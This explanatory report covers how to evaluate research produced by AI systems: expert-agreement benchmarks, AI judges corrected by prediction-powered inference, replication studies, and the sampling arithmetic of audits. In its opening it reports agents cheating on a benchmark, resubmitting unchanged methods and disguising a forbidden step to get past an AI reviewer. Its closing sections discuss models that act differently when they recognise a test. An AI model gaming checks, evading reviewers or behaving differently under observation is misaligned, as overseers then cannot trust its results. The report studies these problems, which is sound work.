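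The comparison does show that people who can define a good test may not need to supply the ideas. When 30 new runs started from a human idea, they did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the AI reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 both produced the runs and reviewed the suspicious ones. Someone would have to read some of the runs the monitor cleared to find out how many cases it missed.

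### How researchers labelled the TASTE proposals

Benchmarks are little help in deciding which research is worth doing, a choice that comes before any scoring. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that choice. The team gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and counted how often a model preferred the same proposal as an experienced researcher. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and the team estimates that human experts would agree 77% of the time.

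Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to questions based mostly on real ones. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also stated how confident they were.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they agreed on 49% of pairs overall, but on 68% of those where the first researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what is important.

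To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each pair's label is that researcher's preference, and the 77% measures how well scores from researchers outside that person's discussion agree with it. For the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

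This filtering makes the labels more reliable but restricts the test to pairs that someone found easy. The result does not show how well models or people would do on closer choices, where the researchers agreed no better than chance.

The labels contain errors even after filtering. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labeller and an outside researcher are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If they agree 77% of the time, each of them is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only about 87% of the labels. The label errors change the scores only a little, since a model that matched 60% of the labels would be right about 64% of the time.

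### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 independent pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5 was at the edge of that range, and the other 18 models were inside it. If all 19 had guessed, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time. The actual range is wider because the same proposals recur in several pairs. Measuring an accuracy of 60% to within 3 percentage points would take more than 1,000 independent pairs.

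Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not simply guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These scores imply that it matched only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. On such pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised the models' scores on these pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the gap between models and people may come from the format of the test.

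Readers raised two more objections in the comments on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. One pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not, and a co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A funder would normally take longer over a four-month project, so neither side's score measures how well it can judge research with adequate time.

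### Judging research by what happens next

Judging research by its outcomes can avoid the problem of experts disagreeing. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design a series of experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight AI research tasks, a model chose the experiments and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so the model's programming skill did not affect the comparison. The human baseline for each task was the best attempt from at least two experts.

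To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be quite small, but it points in the opposite direction to the TASTE result. The two benchmarks test different skills, since TasteVal supplies the research problem and gives a model feedback after every experiment. A model can be good at reaching a measurable goal and still be poor at judging which goals matter.

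In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but were much less similar to its concrete approaches. Unlike TASTE, this test does not depend on a few people's opinions. But it rewards conformity, because a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a miss.

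### Combining many automated judgements with a few human ones

An AI judge that is too unreliable to replace experts may still reduce the number of judgements they have to make. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau et al., 2024) evaluates AI models using prediction-powered inference (PPI), the method Zaytar and colleagues used to correct crop map scores. An AI judge labels all the answers, and a few human labels correct its bias.

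The same method could estimate what share of 10,000 AI-written analyses are sound, if experts read a random sample of them. It would not show which of the unread analyses are unsound.

How many expert labels this saves depends on how accurate the judge is. The table gives the number of expert labels needed with a judge to match the precision of 100 expert labels without one. It assumes that half of the analyses are sound, that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, and that the judge's labels cost nothing. In the adjusted version, the evaluator multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for less accurate judges.

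| Share of cases the judge gets right | Labels needed, basic PPI | Labels needed, adjusted PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 |
| 60% | 160 | 96 |

In the basic version, a judge that is right 75% of the time saves nothing, and one that is right 60% of the time makes matters considerably worse because its mistakes add more noise than its correct answers remove. Adjusting its influence prevents the loss but then saves only 4%. If Fable 5's score on TASTE is typical of AI judges of research proposals, such judges would save experts almost no work on these choices.

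An evaluator usually does not know in advance how accurate the judge is. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents R-AutoEval+, a method for deciding whether a model meets a required standard while limiting the risk of passing one that does not. As human labels arrive, the method reassesses the judge and adjusts how much it relies on it. If the judge is too inaccurate, the method uses only the human labels.

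The paper proves that, when the tolerated risk is low enough, R-AutoEval+ needs on average no more human labels than a test without a judge or an earlier method that does not adapt in this way. This result protects the evaluator from a bad judge but does not guarantee that fewer labels will be needed. It also assumes that the human labels are correct. In TASTE, researchers disagreed so often that extra labels from one of them might mainly have made the estimate of that person's taste more precise.

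### Repeating a sample of published studies

Repeating an experiment is a better check on its claims than anyone's opinion. The largest recent effort of this kind, SCORE, examined social science research done by people. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the programme, which began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers. According to The New York Times (2026), they analysed 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and a DARPA official hoped that AI could eventually predict which studies to trust.

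The replication teams tested 274 claims from 164 of these papers, which came from 54 journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the teams used the original materials where they could, and that other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

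They found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Counting by paper gives 49.3%, with a 95% interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. In this count, a paper with one of its two claims replicated contributes half a success, so papers with many claims do not dominate the result.

Effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The share of variation that two quantities have in common is the square of their correlation, so it fell from about 6% to 1%. Some decline was inevitable because the teams repeated only positive results, which researchers are more likely to report when chance has exaggerated the effect. Because the teams did not repeat negative results, the project also cannot show how often researchers missed a real effect.

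The 164 papers are about 4% of the 3,900. If they are a random sample, the interval of 43.8% to 54.7% is a reasonable estimate of the rate among the rest. If teams tended to choose studies that were cheap or quick to repeat, the rate among the others could be quite different. If we assume nothing about the untested papers, the rate for all 3,900 could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Choosing papers at random therefore matters more here than replicating a few dozen more.

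Replication is also far too slow to keep up with publishing. At its October 2026 rate, arXiv receives 164 papers about every three hours. A model that reliably predicted replication could help people choose which studies to repeat, but its developers would first have to decide what counts as a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the SCORE teams compared thirteen definitions and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% for the same set of studies.

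## Which mapping methods carry over to AI-produced research

Some mapping methods carry over to AI-produced research almost unchanged, because they depend on how people choose the cases to check, not on what the cases are. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate for claims in papers just as it does for cells in a map. Other methods use features of maps that research lacks, such as a distance between any two places.

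Prediction-powered inference (PPI) already links the two fields, since Anastasios Angelopoulos helped to apply it first to forest loss in the Amazon and then to the evaluation of AI models. The wider comparison with mapping is an inference, though researchers have tried some of the counterparts for their own reasons:

| Method for maps | Counterpart for research claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random field sample | Experts check claims or papers drawn at random | Tried on a few papers |
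| Test points as unfamiliar as the map's cells | Test a checker on the mix of errors that real papers contain | Proposed |
| Area of applicability | State the settings in which a result should hold | Inference |
| Error ranges with tested coverage | Compare stated confidence with expert checks | Tried on benchmark scores, an inference for research claims |
| More visits where the model is unsure | More checks where an AI judge is unsure | Tried on surveys and other data, an inference for research claims |

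Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. This resembles the difference between how accurate a map is and how well a model works elsewhere. A random audit measures what share of the finished claims are right, but not how well the same AI system will answer the next question.

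### An audit of 10,000 claims

Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 claims and an AI judge passes 90% of them. Experts check 200 claims at random without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge | 156 | 26 | 182 |
| Failed by the judge | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

In this sample the judge passed 182 claims, but only 160 were right, so it passed 22 too many, or 11% of the sample. PPI subtracts 11 points from the overall pass rate of 90%, giving an estimate that 79% of all the claims are right.

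The margin of error depends on how much the judge's mistakes vary. Count a wrong claim that passed as +1, a right claim that failed as −1 and every other claim as 0. The variance of these numbers is 30/200 − 0.11² ≈ 0.138. With the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.138/200 + 0.9 × 0.1/10,000) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. Without the judge, the experts would have estimated 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points. So 10,000 automated verdicts were worth about 30 more expert checks. The adjusted form of PPI would raise this to about 50.

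Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated system is right, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 85% of claims, and 80% of the claims are right, so it is slightly above that threshold, but it saves only about a fifth of the labels. Larger savings are possible where checking the work is much easier than doing it.

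A judge can agree with experts at a high rate without being able to tell right claims from wrong ones. If 95% of claims are right and the judge passes a random 95% of them, it will agree with the experts about 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues also warn that a judge's bias can vary a great deal from one evaluated model to another. A correction measured on one system's claims may therefore be wrong for its successor's.

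### Rare, grave errors

Suppose the experts also look for fabricated experiments and find none in their 200 claims. If a share r of all claims relied on fabricated experiments, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1.5%. So about 150 of the 10,000 claims could still rely on fabricated experiments. To lower that limit to 10 claims, the experts would have to check about 2,600 and find no fabrication.

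This assumes that they recognise every fabrication they see. If they recognise only half, the fabrication rate could still be about 3% after 200 clean checks.

An AI judge can help find such cases, because experts can check everything it flags. They still need to check a random sample of the claims it doesn't flag, and the same arithmetic applies to that sample.

### Audits that people have tried

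Existing random audits cover very few papers. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of reproducibility in machine learning, had people check 818 outcomes of tasks run on the code of eight randomly chosen papers. They found 39 invalid outcomes, of which the AI auditors Codex and Claude had missed 8 and 15 respectively. Each auditor had also wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes. The auditors' flags are therefore usually right, but an outcome they pass may still be invalid. Eight papers are also a small sample, even with 818 outcomes, because outcomes from the same code are likely to share problems. Mapmakers lose precision in the same way when they sample a few large blocks of neighbouring cells.

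*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a panel of AI models to decide whether AI-written reviews had detected errors planted in papers. To check the panel, one of the researchers judged the reviews of a single randomly drawn paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so it put the detection rate at 34.8%, compared with the researcher's 31.1%. PPI corrects this kind of bias, but one paper isn't enough to estimate how large the bias is in the others.

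A larger review did not select papers at random. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers on AI for about $1,120 each. Volunteers chose which papers to review and covered 140. They flagged integrity problems, such as invented citations or results nobody could verify, in 39 of those (27.9%). Because the volunteers chose the papers, that rate may not hold for the 26 nobody reviewed. The share they would have flagged among all 166 could be from 23% to 39%.

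### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers often test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, because they then know the right answers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, reports that a University of Chicago group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and that the group's best reviewing system found 71.6% of the errors.

That figure applies to the mix of errors that was planted. Suppose a system catches 90% of arithmetic mistakes and 20% of missing controls. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it catches 55% of the errors. If real papers contain nine missing controls for every arithmetic mistake, it catches 27% of their errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* recommends weighting the results by how often each kind of error occurs in a random sample of papers, which is what importance weighting does for maps.

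It also considers an easier way to estimate the real mix of errors. If a system catches a tenth of some kind of error, researchers could assume that ten times as many exist as it finds. This fails for kinds of error that no system catches because, as in importance weighting, it would mean dividing by a catch rate of zero.

### Claims that go beyond their evidence

A research paper could state the models, data and settings to which its result applies, much as an area of applicability marks where a map's score holds. Evidence from *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that write and check papers, suggests this would address a common fault. People audited five AI-written papers by hand. In the four that allowed a comparison between systems, they found one wrong number among 559, but five errors in the 150 sentences that made claims. These errors were claims about a wider class of methods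 or settings than the experiments had tested.

The system's auditor had passed such sentences because it compared them with a list of claims that was already too broad. So stating a range helps only if someone checks it against the experiments.

A result outside its stated range is untested but not necessarily false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) makes a similar point about a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers to their sources. Most of the claims the program could not certify were in fact traceable, so counting every uncertified claim as false would greatly overstate the number of errors.

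### Confidence values and where to look harder

If an AI system attaches a probability to each claim, experts can test the probabilities as mapmakers test prediction intervals. About 90% of the claims given a 90% probability should be right. An audit of 200 claims can test this only roughly. Splitting the claims into ten equal groups by stated probability leaves 20 per group, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points for a true rate of 90%.

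Tests of PPI's confidence intervals are more advanced. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI to rank AI models on three benchmarks, with labels for only 5% of the cases. The intervals contained the true values 89% to 95% of the time. But they describe each model's overall performance, so they don't show which individual answers to trust.

Some methods try to correct an AI judge without any trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines judges that compare answers in pairs and may favour longer ones. The comparisons alone cannot show how much of this preference is bias and how much is due to longer answers being better, so the correction depends on an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test.

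Experts could also spend more of their time on doubtful claims, but as with fieldwork, finding errors and measuring how common they are call for different samples. In the invented audit, 14 of the 18 failed claims were wrong (78%), compared with 26 of the 182 passed claims (14%). If the experts checked 100 claims from each pile, they would expect to find about 92 wrong ones, instead of the 40 in the audit. But even with correct weights, the margin of error for the overall share of wrong claims would grow to 6.2 points, because the passed pile holds nine tenths of the claims and would get only half of the checks. The most precise split puts about 12% of the checks in the failed pile, barely more than the 10% it would get under random sampling.

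Targeting also requires errors to be more common where doubt is greater. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a reason why they may not be. If developers train a system to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. An AI judge with similar training data could miss them too.

It is hard to tell from the FARS reviews whether checks should concentrate on weak papers. Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews with the lowest rating and in 2.0% of those with the highest rating they gave. But the same person rated the paper and looked for problems, and someone who finds an invented result is likely to mark the paper down. Reviewers may also have missed better-hidden problems in the papers they liked. Only random checks among the well-rated papers could settle this.

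### No agreed list and no natural distance

A map comes with a list of its cells, but nobody has a list of all the claims in a body of research. Without that list, each claim's chance of selection is unknown, and random sampling loses its guarantee. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had to extract 50 claims from each AI-written report before auditors could check them. Another team might have divided each report into 20 claims or 200, and the choice affects the result. If every claim counts equally, a report with 19 correct routine claims and one false central claim scores 95%.

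One reply is to draw whole papers at random, since papers are easy to list, and then identify their claims by rules written beforehand. *ARIS* (2026) presents a research system that could make this easier because it records explicit claims and the results behind them. Someone still has to decide how much each claim matters. A claim the system doesn't record has no chance of being checked, like a field that no camera has passed. An experiment that should have been done but wasn't may not appear on any list of claims.

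Research also has no natural measure of distance, so neither distance matching nor masking works. A team could instead hold back whole topics, or the most recent work, when testing an AI judge. It could also use adversarial validation to see how much the checked claims differ from the unchecked ones.

Neither reply ensures that similar-looking claims are equally hard to judge. "This safety method works on current models" and "this safety method will work on next year's models" are nearly the same sentence, but experts can test only the first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests practising on finished research too recent to be in a model's training data, and on tasks that only specialists can judge. Such cases have known answers, but nobody can show that they are as hard as questions about systems that don't exist yet.

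### Results that depend on each other

The audit can correctly estimate the average accuracy of claims and still be a poor guide to whether a research conclusion is right, because the conclusion may need many claims to be right at once. If a conclusion depends on ten claims, each with a 79% chance of being right and with independent errors, the chance that all ten are right is only about 9%.

Shared assumptions cause the opposite problem when several results seem to support each other. Suppose ten papers find that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the only possible error is in an assumption they all share, the chance is one in five. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI agents with the same training may produce more of these shared errors than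 human researchers do. Maps made from other maps can also share errors.

The obvious reply is to record which results depend on which, and to check the most heavily used ones every time instead of leaving their selection to chance. ARIS does part of this. When its first audit finds a problem with an experiment, it doesn't count claims that depend on that experiment as fully supported until the problem is resolved.

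This works for recorded dependencies, but an assumption that every researcher and agent takes for granted may never be recorded. Basing the conclusion on a few key papers would leave fewer connections to check, but the conclusion would then depend on who chose those papers.

### When the experts are wrong

Surveyors can push a probe into the ground to measure peat, but experts may have no comparable way to check a research claim. In the TASTE experiment, researchers who separately judged safety proposals agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Every method that uses expert labels fails if the labels are systematically wrong.

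In the invented audit, PPI estimated that 21% of claims were wrong. If the experts miss a third of all wrong claims and never reject a right one, the real figure is 31.5%. The 5.2-point margin doesn't include this error, and checking more claims would not reduce the error.

Independent judgements from several experts can expose careless mistakes and differences of opinion. FARS tried this for 95 papers, and reviewers gave identical ratings to only 28.4% of them. The number of reviewers affected which papers scored well. Nobody gave a rating above 6, the threshold for acceptance, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it that rating. Of the 45 papers with a single reviewer, 14 averaged 6, compared with 2 of the other 95. Reviewers reported using a language model for about three quarters of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summaries, so their judgements may not be fully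 independent of AI.

Another reply is to measure what experts miss by planting errors in the papers they check. DiscoveryAgent's developers recruited eight machine-learning researchers for such an experiment, with 25 planted errors per paper, and gave half of them an AI audit agent. Auditors could use results like these to correct an audit, but only for errors like the planted ones. The results can't reveal a mistaken belief that the experts share with the people who planted the errors.

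Scientists have usually corrected such beliefs with new experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity changed their minds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that safety researchers may not get this chance, because a team could release a dangerous system first. This is less of a problem for faults that benchmarks can measure, the kind Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers to work on.

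### When a system recognises the test

Even a random set of test questions can misrepresent an AI system's ordinary behaviour, because the system may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Bog surveys don't have this problem, since measuring a bog's depth doesn't change it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all distinguish internally between test prompts and prompts from normal use. A simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity could score a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time.

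Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance with requests differed by more than 1% between the two situations for only 5 of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Newer evidence gives more reason for concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate,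 nobody can correct the test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

For written research, auditors can choose what to check after the work is finished. If they also store the original code and logs where the AI system cannot access them, it cannot improve the papers after they are selected. The system may still predict an audit and do careful work only on what auditors usually check.

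Late selection also doesn't help when the research is about an AI model's behaviour. An honest and careful paper can report that a model is safe because the model behaved well during the experiments, and auditors who repeat the experiments would get the same result. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, and although it worked on behaviour that researchers trained on purpose, it may not work on behaviour that arose by itself.

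Auditors could learn how a model behaves in everyday work, without staging tests, by drawing a random sample from records of ordinary use. But the sample could not include the most important situations, those in which the model could cause serious harm, because developers can't safely create them just to see what the model does.
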